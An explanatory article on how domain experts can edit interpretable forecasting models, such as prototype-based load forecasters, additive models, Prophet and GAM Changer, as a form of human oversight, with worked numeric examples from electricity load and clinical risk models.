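# Expert editing of interpretable forecasting models as a form of human oversight

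## What does it mean to edit part of a forecasting model?

In expert editing, a person who knows the field deliberately changes part of the forecasting model itself. The model must have parts that people can read, such as a set of typical daily curves or one curve for each input variable. Changing one of these parts changes every later forecast that uses it. Most of the direct experiments concern electricity load, the demand for power on a grid at a given time. *ElecLoad* (2026), a paper on forecasting around public events, explains that grid operators need load forecasts to decide how much electricity to buy, which generators to schedule and how much reserve to hold.

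Suppose an operator in a Chinese province opens such a model and finds a single curve for all holidays, but knows that Spring Festival, the Chinese New Year, affects electricity consumption differently from the others. *Mid-Long Term Daily Electricity Consumption Forecasting Based on Piecewise Linear Regression* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that in one region the festival affected daily consumption for about 21 days, longer than the official seven-day holiday, and that the effect was strongest around the fourth day of that holiday. A yes-or-no holiday input cannot represent this pattern because it gives every day of the holiday the same effect.

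The operator's remedy is to give Spring Festival its own curve. *ProtoTS* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster that allows this. It builds each forecast from prototypes, which are learned typical curves. On one of the paper's synthetic load datasets, training automatically split the holiday prototype into one curve for Spring Festival, with a stronger evening peak and a flatter midday, and another for the remaining holidays. The researchers knew that people behave differently before and during the festival, so they split the Spring Festival prototype again by hand. The error on Spring Festival forecasts then fell by about 9%.

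### Forecasts and their errors

A forecast is a set of predicted values for future times. The horizon is the stretch of time it covers, and the look-back window is the recent history that the model receives as input. Peng and colleagues used load readings at 15-minute intervals, with a look-back window of 384 readings (four days) and a horizon of 96 (one day). Each model in the benchmark from *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (2026) similarly runs once a day at midnight and predicts the next 48 half-hours.

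Covariates are the inputs other than the load series itself. Peng and colleagues supplied 22, of which 14 describe the date and time and eight describe the weather. Some covariates for the coming day, such as a holiday flag, are known with certainty, while others, such as temperature, are themselves forecasts. The four days of recent load that the model receives don't include last year's Spring Festival, so anything it predicts about the festival must come from the covariates and the parts it learned in training.

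Training data are the past observations from which the model learns those parts. Held-out data are observations that nobody used to train the model or choose an edit. Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting time series with constraints*, trained models of French electricity demand on data from January 2013 to the start of September 2022 and tested them on the following six months. An expert can easily spoil this separation between training and held-out data. If an expert studies last winter's errors, redraws a curve to remove them and then scores the new model on last winter, the score only measures how well the edit fits the errors that prompted it.

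Two measures of error recur in this field. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared misses. For N forecasts ŷ of actual values y:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|  and  MSE = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

An invented example with four points shows the difference.

| Time | Actual load (GW) | Forecast (GW) | Absolute error | Squared error |
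|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | 50 | 52 | 2 | 4 |
| 12:00 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 1 |
| 18:00 | 80 | 74 | 6 | 36 |
| 24:00 | 70 | 71 | 1 | 1 |

The absolute errors sum to 10, so the MAE is 10/4 = 2.5 GW. The squared errors sum to 42, so the MSE is 42/4 = 10.5 squared gigawatts. A forecast that missed by 2.5 GW at all four times would have the same MAE but an MSE of only 6.25. Squaring gives more weight to the one large miss at the evening peak, and on a grid a large miss can matter most. *Interactive Generalized Additive Model and Its Applications in Electric Load Forecasting* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) cites the California grid operator's finding that it had under-scheduled demand by about 4.5% in the day-ahead market, and that this was the main cause of its rotating blackouts in August 2020.

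Averages over a long period can also hide an edit's effect. If the errors on nine festival days are no larger than on other days, halving them lowers the year's average error by little more than 1%. Researchers therefore often score the affected days separately, as Doumèche and colleagues did when they reported errors with and without holidays.

### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

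Some models are readable because people can inspect the parts that calculate the forecast. The simplest example is an additive model, which predicts load as a base level plus one contribution per input. A curve called a shape function gives each input's contribution at each of its values. Suppose the base is 50 GW, the temperature curve adds 8 GW at 35 °C, and the holiday term subtracts 6 GW, so the forecast is 52 GW. If an expert raises the temperature curve to 9 GW at 35 °C and changes nothing else, the forecast becomes 53 GW, because the model calculates with the same curve the expert edited.

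Other models, including most deep neural networks, spread their calculation over many thousands of numbers that mean nothing individually. Researchers explain such models afterwards with separate methods such as SHAP, which divides one prediction among the inputs, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the opaque one's behaviour near a single case. Either method might produce a chart in which temperature accounts for 8 GW of today's forecast. Changing the 8 to a 9 would change the chart but not the network. To change the network, someone would have to find which of its numbers produce the effect, and those numbers also feed into other forecasts.

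In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) make this argument for GAM Changer, their tool for editing additive models, which physicians have used on clinical risk models. They argue that edits guided by after-the-fact explanations reach only a small part of a model's behaviour and are likely to have unknown effects. Their examples of such edits involve neural networks that generate images, translate or write text, so they offer no direct evidence about forecasting models. The argument still applies to forecasting models, because it depends on whether the expert has a working part of the model to edit or only a description of the model.

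However, a model may be only partly readable. In ProtoTS, an expert can read the prototype curves and see which days each one is active on. But a neural network determines how much each curve contributes to a forecast, and it compresses load, weather and calendar data into a list of numbers that nobody can read directly. Even the name "Spring Festival" was added by the researchers after they looked at the curve and its covariates.

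### Where a person can act

An operator who wants better Spring Festival forecasts can change the training data, the model's components, the constraints on the model, or the finished forecast.

Changing the training data is the least direct way to edit a model, because the expert chooses how much each day counts and the training procedure then fits the curves. In Yang and colleagues' tool, the expert selects a stretch of past days and clicks a button that doubles their weight in the next round of training. Experts can also exclude some days entirely, as Lan and colleagues did with data from January to March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

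Editing, in the narrow sense, means changing a model's components, which are its readable parts. Splitting replaces a component with two or more finer ones. For example, a root prototype for holidays might get child prototypes for Spring Festival and for other holidays. Adding introduces a component that training did not produce, such as a prototype for a new kind of day. Redrawing changes a curve by hand, for instance by raising its evening peak. Deleting removes a component and its contribution to every forecast.

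After any of these edits, the expert may refit the model, which means training it again with the edited part fixed, constrained or free to change. If the part is free to change, refitting can move it back towards its old shape, because that shape still fits the old data better. A split normally needs a refit to produce the new curves. In the ProtoTS case, the researchers chose which prototype to split, and training then produced the two new curves.

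A constraint is a rule that the learned parts must obey. Yang and colleagues let experts require that a curve rise, fall, or bend upwards or downwards over a chosen range, and the model then refits under that rule. Constraints can also link several forecasts. Doumèche and colleagues give the example of northern and southern French load, which must add up to the national figure. Constraints suit what experts tend to know. According to Yang and colleagues, power engineers can generally describe the shape of the curve that links temperature to load, but cannot put exact amounts on it.

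Last, a person can overwrite the finished forecast, a step known as judgmental adjustment. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent do this for forecasts of daily ticket sales on one Chinese air route. The forecaster predicted ordinary sales levels throughout Spring Festival 2026. The agent replaced those values with ones modelled on the previous year's festival, and the mean absolute error over the nine days fell from 857 to 102 on the dataset's arbitrary scale. Prophet, a widely used forecasting program that did have holiday information, had an error of 507 because it applied a nearly uniform holiday effect and missed the depth of the trough. The agent's improvement was large, but it was measured on only one holiday and one route. The adjustment also left the forecaster unchanged, so the same correction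 will be needed next year.

### What experts know and where they go wrong

The case for letting experts change a model rests on days that the data barely cover, such as holidays. Holiday dates are known years ahead, but the effect of a holiday on load is hard to estimate because the holiday usually occurs once a year, as *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) notes. The load data used for ProtoTS span three years, so they include about three Spring Festivals. Pooling all holidays gives more examples but mixes days with different load patterns. *Rule-based Autoregressive Moving Average Models for Forecasting Load on Special Days* (2018) shows that in France the shape of the daily load curve varies between special days. The resulting errors can be large. For one group of households in *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities*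 (2025), a neural forecaster's daily error stayed around 10% from October to mid-December but reached 36.6% on one day in the Christmas holidays.

The training data may contain no examples of record heat at all. Yang and colleagues found that above 39 °C, where their data from Henan province were sparse, three existing additive-model programs failed to continue the upward trend of load with temperature. An engineer would expect air conditioning to keep raising load, at least until nearly every unit is running. Load does exceed past records. *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) reported six weeks in which the weekly average peak load in Texas stayed above a record from 2023. *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that during a July heat wave, PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, expected demand that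 could break its 2006 summer record of 165,563 MW.

Governments also change the holiday calendar. *China extends public holidays by two days* (Xinhua, 2024) reported in November 2024 that the eve of the Lunar New Year would become a public holiday from January 2025. According to *Longer Spring Festival break fuels travel boom* (China Daily, 2026), the whole break, including adjoining days off, lasted seven days in 2023, eight in 2024 and 2025, and nine in 2026. An operator could learn about the nine-day break from the news, but a model trained on data from 2023 to 2025 had no example of one.

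Models can adapt to some changes in demand without an expert. During the energy crisis of winter 2022–23, French demand was 10% below its historical trend, and Doumèche and colleagues' additive model overestimated it. A version that kept adjusting its curves as new data arrived largely corrected the bias and cut the root mean squared error from 1.95 to 1.14 GW. But automatic updating can respond only after data on the new pattern arrive, which is late for a nine-day holiday.

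Experts can also be wrong, often by applying a sound rule where it doesn't hold. For example, the Christmas dip in load is obvious in Germany but much less visible in France, where electric heating dominates winter demand. One correction can create the need for another. When Yang and colleagues increased the weight of very hot days, the temperature curve went wrong at the cool end, so they required load to rise with temperature between 0 and 25 °C. That rule is reasonable for their data, which cover only May to October, but it would be false in a year-round model because cold weather raises load through heating. Liao and colleagues cite earlier research that found bias, overreaction and undocumented changes when people adjusted finished forecasts.

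These failings matter for human oversight, which means people having the ability and authority to understand, check, correct and stop a system. Legislators have begun to write it into law. Editing gives an expert a way to correct a model. The operator who splits the holiday curve still needs to know whether forecasts for ordinary working days will stay the same, and whether anyone can prove this beforehand. Whether the edit makes forecasts more accurate is a separate question that has to be tested on held-out festivals, and there is only one each year. The operator may also have misread the curve. If the prototype labelled "Spring Festival" is also active on other quiet winter days, the edit will change those forecasts too.

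## How does an expert split, add or edit a prototype?

Each prototype in ProtoTS has a curve, which an expert can read, and a position, which is a list of numbers that places the prototype in the model's internal space. To forecast a day, the model locates that day in the same space, measures its distance from every prototype and blends the curves, giving more weight to the nearer ones. A load engineer can redraw an evening peak, but nobody can choose a position by hand in a space that may have hundreds of dimensions, so the position has to come from training or from an example.

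### How the model places a day

In the load experiments of Peng and colleagues, the network receives 480 time steps for each forecast, covering the past four days and the day ahead. Every step contains the covariates, but only the past steps contain the load. The network first converts each input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. A small neural network converts the load, and each continuous covariate, such as humidity, has a small network of its own. Each discrete covariate, such as the day of the week or the lunar month, has a lookup table with one row for every possible value.

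It makes sense to treat day of the week and humidity differently because the first is a label and the second is a quantity. The dataset codes Monday as 0, Thursday as 3 and Sunday as 6, but these numbers only identify the days. A lookup table lets the model learn about Sunday independently of the other days. Similar humidity values, however, should usually have similar effects.

The network then adds up all the embeddings for a time step. With 22 covariates, the sum contains much that doesn't help predict load, so the network passes it through a bottleneck, which compresses it into far fewer numbers and then expands it again. Training favors compressed numbers that retain what best predicts load. The network applies the bottleneck first across the features within each time step and then across the time steps, and can repeat the process up to three times. Finally, a weighted sum over the 480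 steps produces a single list of numbers, which is the day's position.

Using separate input channels and a bottleneck layer both improved accuracy. In one of the four regions, the full model's mean absolute error was 0.112 on normalised load. The error rose to 0.130 when the researchers sent all inputs through one channel, and to 0.160 when they removed the bottleneck. But an expert can't edit this bottleneck as they could a concept bottleneck, whose units stand for named concepts that a person could check and correct.

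The model calculates a day's position entirely from its inputs, so an edit can only separate days whose inputs differ. The Spring Festival edit had a chance of working because the covariates include the lunar month and lunar day. Suppose instead that a large steelworks closes on some holidays and stays open on others. An expert might want two holiday curves, but if no covariate records the closure, the model can distinguish the two kinds of holiday only through any effect the closure has had on the past four days of load.

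### From distances to a forecast

Peng and colleagues use ordinary straight-line distance. If dᵢ is the distance between the day and prototype i, the prototype's weight is

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

This function, known as softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights add up to 1. Each extra unit of distance divides a prototype's weight, relative to the others, by about 2.7. When the model has only root prototypes, its forecast is

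Ŷ = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the curve of prototype i. The model calculates one set of weights per forecast and uses it at every time step. It also lines the curves up with the forecast window, so a forecast that began at noon would start from each curve's noon value.

An invented example shows the calculation for 19:00 on a day during Spring Festival, with three root prototypes and load in arbitrary units.

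| Root prototype | Distance | exp(−distance) | Weight | Curve at 19:00 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 1 | 0.368 | 0.665 | 100 | 66.5 |
| Winter | 2 | 0.135 | 0.245 | 80 | 19.6 |
| Non-workday | 3 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 60 | 5.4 |

The contributions add up to a forecast of 91.5.

A blend like this can't leave the range of the curves that go into it. At 19:00 the forecast must lie between 60 and 100, whatever the weather or the date. If the evening peak at the next festival reaches 115, no set of weights can predict it unless someone raises a curve or retrains the model. This is a reason to want expert edits where demand is likely to exceed its past records.

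The weights can also hide how unusual a day is. They depend only on the differences between the distances, so a day at distances of 11, 12 and 13 gets the same weights as the day in the table, even though it is far from every prototype. An expert who sees a holiday weight of 0.665 would also need to see the distances to tell whether the day closely resembles past holidays or only resembles them more than it does the other prototypes.

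Peng and colleagues want a few main prototypes to account for most of each forecast, because a blend of two curves is easier to follow than a blend of twelve. They therefore add a term to the training loss based on entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. Entropy is −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ. For the weights in the example it is 0.83. It would be 0 if one prototype had all the weight, and 1.10 if the three had equal shares. The paper gives the loss as

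Loss = |Ŷ − Y| + Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ

where the first part is the absolute forecast error. The second part is entropy with its sign reversed. Training tries to make the loss small, so this formula, taken literally, would reward evenly spread weights, which is the opposite of what the researchers intend. A minus sign before the sum would match their aim.

The error may be only a typo, but the sign matters to anyone who rebuilds the model from the paper and then edits it. Redrawing the holiday curve mostly changes forecasts for holidays if the weights are concentrated, but it changes nearly every forecast in the year if they are spread evenly.

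### Splitting a prototype

ProtoTS learns its prototypes in stages. It first trains the root prototypes until the error stops improving, and then splits them into children, each with its own curve and position. The children of a root compete only with one another. If dᵢₖ is the distance from the day to child k of root i, the child's weight within its family is

vᵢₖ = exp(−dᵢₖ) / Σₘ exp(−dᵢₘ)

and the forecast becomes

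Ŷ = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₖ vᵢₖ pᵢₖ

The root's weight sets the share of the forecast that goes to the whole family, and the child weights divide that share. An unsplit root keeps its own curve.

Suppose an expert splits the holiday prototype from the table into one child for Spring Festival and another for other holidays. The Spring Festival child lies at a distance of 0.5 and has a value of 110 at 19:00. The child for other holidays lies at 1.5 and has a value of 80. Their weights within the family are 0.731 and 0.269, so the family's value is

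0.731 × 110 + 0.269 × 80 = 101.9

The holiday family still has a weight of 0.665, and the winter and non-workday prototypes haven't changed. The new forecast is

0.665 × 101.9 + 0.245 × 80 + 0.090 × 60 = 92.8

The new Spring Festival curve is 10 units above the old holiday curve, but the forecast rises by only 1.3. Over a quarter of the family's share still goes to the curve for other holidays, and a third of the forecast comes from outside the family. If an expert wanted a larger change, training would have to place the festival days closer to their own prototype.

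This split is softer than one in a decision tree, where each case follows a single branch. Giving Spring Festival its own branch in a tree would leave the forecasts for all other holidays to the remaining branch, whereas the Spring Festival curve in ProtoTS contributes at least a little to every forecast, including those for other holidays. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (2020) describes BaobabView, an interface that lets experts use their knowledge of the field to grow and prune decision trees.

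A split also removes the parent's curve from the forecast calculation. The two-level formula uses the children's curves instead, though the root's position still helps to set the family's weight. Raising the evening peak of the holiday curve at the top of the tree would therefore not change the forecast. To change it, the expert has to redraw the curves of the leaves, which are the prototypes without children.

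#### Choosing what to split

Without an expert, an error-based rule picks the prototypes to split. For each leaf, the algorithm takes the cases in which that leaf is among the most similar prototypes and averages the forecast error over them. A high average suggests that one curve fits the days that rely on it poorly, so the leaf becomes a candidate for splitting.

Because the rule averages the error within each leaf, it can favour splitting a leaf that represents only a few days. Suppose a workday leaf is among the most similar leaves for 700 days, with an average error of 2, and a holiday leaf is among the most similar for 30 days, with an average error of 5. The rule favours splitting the holiday leaf, even though the workday leaf has a much larger total error (1,400 against 150).

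However, the average can't show why the error is high. Thirty holidays might contain two regular patterns merged into one curve, and a split should then help. Or the load on those days might be erratic, and two curves would fit the noise in the training data without predicting the next holiday any better. An expert may know which explanation is right, and may also know that a leaf with an unremarkable average contains a few days that behave differently from the rest.

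The expert can find such a leaf using Peng and colleagues' chart, in which coloured bars show how active each prototype is on each day. The model in their case study had six root prototypes, each with two children. The researchers named the roots workdays, non-workdays, holidays, winter, mild temperature and summer. The workday curve had a single afternoon peak, while the holiday curve had two peaks. The researchers took the two peaks to mean that industry had paused and that households were driving the load.

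They then overrode the rule and chose the Spring Festival leaf themselves, which took the model from 12 leaves to 13. Training produced a base curve that stays active throughout the festival and a special curve that becomes active on the first day of the lunar year and gains weight each day, rather than the separate pre-holiday and holiday curves they had in mind. As the special curve gains weight, daytime load falls and the evening peak grows. The forecast therefore changes gradually over the festival, whereas an expert drawing two separate curves by hand might have made it change abruptly.

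Training thus found the positions and the active dates as well as the curves. This suits an expert who knows that a pattern exists but couldn't draw it. However, the new curves can represent something other than what the expert had in mind, so the expert has to inspect them after training.

Peng and colleagues do not specify which parts of the model they retrained after the manual split. If they retrained only the two new leaves, every root prototype kept its weight on every day, and the edit could change a forecast only to the extent that the old Spring Festival leaf had contributed to it. If they also retrained the network that places the days, distances to all the prototypes could shift, which could change even the forecast for an ordinary working day in June. Peng and colleagues have released their source code, and anyone repeating the edit should establish which parts are retrained before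 comparing forecasts from before and after it.

### Redrawing a curve or adding a root

Peng and colleagues propose that, besides splitting prototypes, experts could add new root prototypes or edit a curve directly, but they report no test of either operation. In their introduction, they cite the case study as an example of refining a prototype's curve, but the edit in that case study is the Spring Festival split. In their user study, they asked participants to interpret the model's explanations but did not ask them to edit anything.

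Redrawing has the more predictable effect of these two operations, because it needs no new position. In the original example, before the split, suppose the expert raises the holiday curve at 19:00 from 100 to 110. The holiday weight is 0.665, so the forecast rises by 6.65, from 91.5 to 98.2. On a day when the holiday weight is 0.05, the same edit adds only 0.5. The model needs no retraining. Before making the edit, the expert could calculate its effect on every past day by multiplying the change in the curve by the prototype's weight on that day.

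After the split, the expert would have to redraw a child's curve. The Spring Festival child has an overall weight of 0.665 × 0.731, or 0.486, so raising its curve from 110 to 120 would add about 4.9 to the forecast. To raise the forecast by 10, the expert would have to raise the curve by more than 20, which would overshoot on any day when the child had nearly all the weight. The correct size of an edit therefore depends on the weights as well as on what the expert knows about load.

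Adding a root is harder. An operator might want a prototype for typhoon days, when offices and factories close. The operator might be able to sketch the curve, but the model also needs a position for it, which determines which days use it. Peng and colleagues don't explain how to set this position. Training could find one if the data contain enough typhoons, but then the operator would have less need to add the prototype by hand.

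Adding a root also reduces the weight of every existing root, because all roots share the same softmax. For example, if the typhoon prototype has a value of 40 at 19:00 and lies at a distance of 5 from the Spring Festival day in the table, it gets a weight of 0.012. The forecast for that day then falls from 91.5 to 90.9, even though the festival has nothing to do with typhoons. The change is small because the distance is large. If the new prototype were at a distance of 2, it would have the same weight as the winter prototype.

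The researchers' list does not include deletion, but the effect of deleting a prototype follows from the formula. If someone deleted the holiday root from the original example and changed nothing else, the winter and non-workday prototypes would take over its weight, with shares of 0.731 and 0.269, and the forecast would drop to 74.6. Because a deleted prototype's weight goes to the next nearest ones, the expert should check that those are sensible substitutes.

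### Tying a prototype to a real case

ProSeNet, an earlier model from 2019, has an answer to the problem of setting a position. It assigns a sequence, such as a sentence or a log of events, to a category by comparing it with a few prototypes, each of which is an exemplar, meaning an actual case from the field. Because ProSeNet is a classifier, its evidence bears on forecasting only by analogy. In ProSeNet and similar models, a prototype leads to a single output, such as a category. Peng and colleagues believe that ProtoTS is the first model to turn each prototype into a whole sequence of outputs, such as 96 load values.

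Users can create, revise or delete ProSeNet's prototypes. To create one, a user chooses a sequence that represents an important kind of case. The model's encoder, which converts sequences into positions, then calculates the new prototype's position, so the user doesn't have to. In a classifier of restaurant reviews, for example, a user who notices that no prototype covers reviews that praise the food but complain about the service could choose a short, clear review of that kind.

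The model then trains again, which changes the encoder and gives every sequence a new position. A prototype left at its old position might end up close to quite different reviews. ProSeNet therefore ties each user-specified prototype to its chosen sequence. When the encoder changes, the prototype moves to that sequence's new position, so the user knows that the same review is still the prototype after training.

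This guarantees which case the prototype represents, but the rest of the model's behaviour can still change, including which cases resemble the prototype. Training moves all the other sequences too, so a review that was close to the new prototype before training may be further away afterwards.

*ProtoSteer*, a later paper, describes a visual interface for this kind of editing. It is motivated by the opacity of deep sequence models, which makes it hard for specialists in health care, language processing and event-log analysis to contribute what they know to the models used in their fields. The interface displays the prototypes in four linked views. According to *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning*, users add, delete or revise prototypes in these views, and the system then retrains the model with those changes in place.

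A ProtoTS operator could borrow the idea to add a root for typhoon days. The operator would pass the weather, calendar and load data from one well-recorded typhoon day through the network and use the resulting position for the new prototype. For a holiday arrangement that has never occurred, the operator could construct the inputs, because the calendar is known in advance. Peng and colleagues describe no such procedure, and a prototype based on one day would be unreliable because its position would also reflect that day's temperature and recent load. Averaging the positions of several typhoon days would reduce this problem.

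ProSeNet's approach also has a drawback, because an exemplar is a real case and includes that case's irregularities. A ProtoTS curve can be an idealised shape that no single day matched, so an engineer who wants a cleaner evening peak than any recorded holiday shows can draw one. In a model built only from exemplars, the engineer would have to find a real day that comes close.

An edit in ProSeNet and a split in ProtoTS both require retraining, so an expert must wait to see what would happen if the model relied on a particular prototype. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) addresses this delay for image classifiers with Proto-RSet, a method that draws on a large set of models that fit the data about equally well. When a user requires a particular prototype, Proto-RSet finds a model in the set that uses it.

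In the experiments, the researchers required the model to use randomly chosen prototypes, up to 100 times per setting when they measured speed. Proto-RSet maintained test accuracy in all cases and was orders of magnitude faster than retraining. Forcing the prototype into the existing model was nearly instantaneous but sharply reduced accuracy. Accuracy also fell sharply when the model was retrained after the prototype was forced in, so retraining won't necessarily repair a clumsy edit. Because the prototypes were chosen at random, the experiment shows that the method can accommodate requests quickly, but not that an expert's requests would improve the classifier. Requiring a prototype that the model has already learned is also easier than inventing one for a kind of day that the data barely contain.

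### The limits of ProtoTS

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ProtoTS suits series with repeating patterns. Electricity load has a strong daily cycle, and a small set of typical days covers most of the year. An irregular series needs more prototypes, which makes the model harder to read and edit. On daily exchange rates, for example, ProtoTS had a mean squared error of 0.380 averaged over four horizons, compared with 0.354 for a much simpler linear model.

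Even for load, there is a trade-off between accuracy and readability. When the researchers raised the number of root prototypes from 6 to 18, the error fell at first and then levelled off. They use a tree to get both, since an expert can start with six curves and open only the relevant branch. But the settings they searched allowed up to 12 roots, three levels and three children per prototype, so a full tree would have 108 leaf curves. The forecast uses the leaf curves, so an expert who reads only the top of the tree would be relying on a summary.

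They also acknowledge that editing takes domain knowledge and manual work. Some fields have few available experts, and some expertise is hard to put into a form that the model can use. In the Spring Festival case, the researchers who had built the model made the edit. They knew what a leaf was, how to read the activation chart and how to start another round of training. The case study doesn't address whether a grid operator could do the same with an afternoon's instruction.

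The last limit is computing time. On the same hardware and settings, one training iteration took 40.8 milliseconds for ProtoTS, compared with 19.5 for TimeXer, 12.5 for iTransformer and 11.1 for TiDE, three neural forecasters without editable prototypes. ProtoTS thus takes two to four times as long per iteration, which Peng and colleagues attribute to its separate embeddings and tree of prototypes. These figures don't give the total training time, because models can need different numbers of iterations. The researchers trained for at most 30 passes through the data on a single graphics processor, so the time needed is modest for a model that is trained once. It adds up for an expert who wants to try five splits, refitting the model for each and repeating each refit with several random seeds to check that the improvement isn't luck.

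## How does an expert edit the curves of an additive model?

When an expert raises part of an additive model's curve by 1 GW, every forecast that uses that part rises by exactly 1 GW. The model adds its curves without weights, unlike ProtoTS, where the effect of redrawing a curve depends on the prototype's weight that day.

### One curve for each input

An additive model with D inputs predicts load as

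ŷ = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

where β₀ is the base level and each f is the shape function of one input. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) traces the readability of this structure to the fact that each input appears in only one term, independently of the others. An expert can therefore plot the temperature curve on its own and change it without altering the curve for holidays or for the hour of the day.

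In the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used kind of additive model, each curve is a series of flat steps. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025) compare such a curve to a lookup table in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*. The model finds the range that contains the input's value and uses the number listed for that range. An expert edits the curve by replacing some of these numbers.

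The formula also works for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient will die. The sum is then the log-odds of the event, and a link function converts it into a probability. An edit that adds 0.5 to the sum raises a 50% risk to 62%, but a 2% risk to only 3.3%. Load models normally don't need this conversion, because the sum is the forecast.

The height of a curve means little without a reference level. If an expert raised the whole temperature curve by 5 GW and lowered the base by 5 GW, no forecast would change. EBMs set the reference level by shifting each curve so that it averages zero over the training data. A value of zero therefore means that the input has its average effect, rather than no effect.

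Some additive models also include interaction terms, which depend on two inputs. For example, a term for temperature and hour can represent air conditioning that adds more load at 15:00 than at 04:00. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) warns that part of an input's contribution could move between its own curve and its interaction terms without changing any prediction. EBMs prevent this with a step called purification, which assigns everything an input contributes on its own to that input's curve. An expert who edits only the temperature curve still leaves the temperature-and-hour term unchanged.

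One effect can also be spread across several curves. The load model of Yang and colleagues has no interaction terms, but it includes both current and past temperatures, because load keeps climbing when hot weather lasts for days. It includes past load too. An expert who looks only at the curve for current temperature sees just part of a heat wave's effect on the forecast.

### Prophet: dates and limits from the analyst, amounts from the data

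Prophet, the program that underestimated the Spring Festival trough in ticket sales, was an early attempt to give forecasting models parts that non-specialists could adjust. Taylor and Letham (2018), in *Forecasting at Scale*, designed it at Facebook for analysts who know their product well but have little training in forecasting. Its formula resembles an additive model in which every curve is a function of time:

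y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + ε(t)

Here g is the trend, s contains the weekly and yearly cycles, h contains the holiday effects, and ε is the variation the model doesn't capture. Analysts supply facts about the series instead of redrawing these parts, and the program uses those facts to refit the whole model.

One such fact is a limit on growth. For a quantity that will eventually level off, the trend in its simplest form is

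g(t) = C / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

where C is the ceiling, k is the growth rate and m is the time at which the trend reaches half the ceiling. The analyst sets C, which can itself change over time. For the number of Facebook users in a region, it might be the number of people with internet access. A utility that forecasts the load from electric cars could similarly base its ceiling on the number of registered vehicles.

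Analysts can also specify change points, dates when the growth rate may change, such as the day of a product launch. The program then estimates the size of each change from the data. If the analyst gives no dates, the program uses many candidate dates, perhaps one a month, and shrinks most of the changes towards zero. A single setting controls the strength of this shrinkage. Change points work only for changes that already appear in the data. If a large factory will open next month, a change point on that date has no effect, because there are no later observations to estimate its size from.

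The analyst provides a list of holidays with their past and future dates. The program estimates one amount for each holiday and applies it every time the holiday recurs. It can also estimate separate amounts for the surrounding days. An analyst could give each of the 21 days that Spring Festival affects its own amount, but with three years of data, each amount would be estimated from three observations.

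Taylor and Letham pair Prophet with a procedure that helps analysts find where the model may need changes. The system makes forecasts from several past dates, using only the data available at the time, and compares them with what happened. If every forecasting method has a large error on the same day, that day may be an outlier that the analyst should remove. If the error jumps between one starting date and the next, the series may need a new change point. With its default settings, Prophet was more accurate than four automatic methods at forecasting the number of events that Facebook users created, but Taylor and Letham had only anecdotal evidence that analysts' adjustments helped.

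### Redrawing a curve directly

GAM Changer, by Wang and colleagues, lets the expert edit the learned curves directly. The expert loads a trained model, selects part of one curve and applies an editing tool. The edit doesn't retrain the model or change any other curve. The table shows what each tool does to five neighbouring steps with invented values of 10, 16, 12, 12 and 18, assuming each step represents the same number of cases.

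| Tool | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Shifts the selection up or down, here by 2 | 12, 18, 14, 14, 20 |
| Interpolate | Draws a straight line between the two ends | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 |
| Align left | Copies the leftmost value | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Align to average | Copies the average value | 13.6, 13.6, 13.6, 13.6, 13.6 |
| Delete | Sets the selection to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Make increasing | Removes any fall, with the smallest possible change | 10, 13.33, 13.33, 13.33, 18 |

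The last tool uses isotonic regression, which finds the sequence with the smallest sum of squared changes from the original, out of all sequences that never fall. It averages neighbouring values that are out of order. In the example, 16 comes before 12, so the method replaces both with their average, 14. The next value, 12, is below 14, so the method replaces all three with their average, 13.33. The values 10 and 18 are already in order and don't change.

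GAM Changer weights this average by the number of cases in each step. If the value of 16 comes from only two days and each value of 12 from 100 days, the weighted average is 12.04, so the tool almost erases the peak and barely changes the other values. This is sensible if the two days were a fluke. But if they were the only examples of a rare but real pattern, the tool removes a pattern that the expert may most want to keep.

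#### Clinical examples

The main examples of direct editing come from clinical risk models, which classify patients rather than forecast a series. Wang and colleagues edited a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, trained on the records of 14,199 patients. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, probably because they had received earlier and more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might deny them the care that had kept them alive. The researchers deleted the effect, which gave patients with asthma an average risk. They considered this edit cautious because the true risk without special care could be above average.

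Accuracy on past records can't show whether this edit was right, because the edit concerns what would happen if the hospital treated patients differently. In the records, patients with asthma did fare better, so a model that predicts the opposite will fit those records less well.

The same model's risk curve dropped sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. Few patients were that old, and the physicians feared that the model would deprive them of care. The researchers used the align tool to give patients over 100 the same risk as slightly younger patients. Accuracy on the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool fell by 0.0004, which corresponds to two patients, and two of the 28 patients whom the edit affected became false alarms. The 5,000 came from the training data, so the figure doesn't measure how the edited model would perform on new patients.

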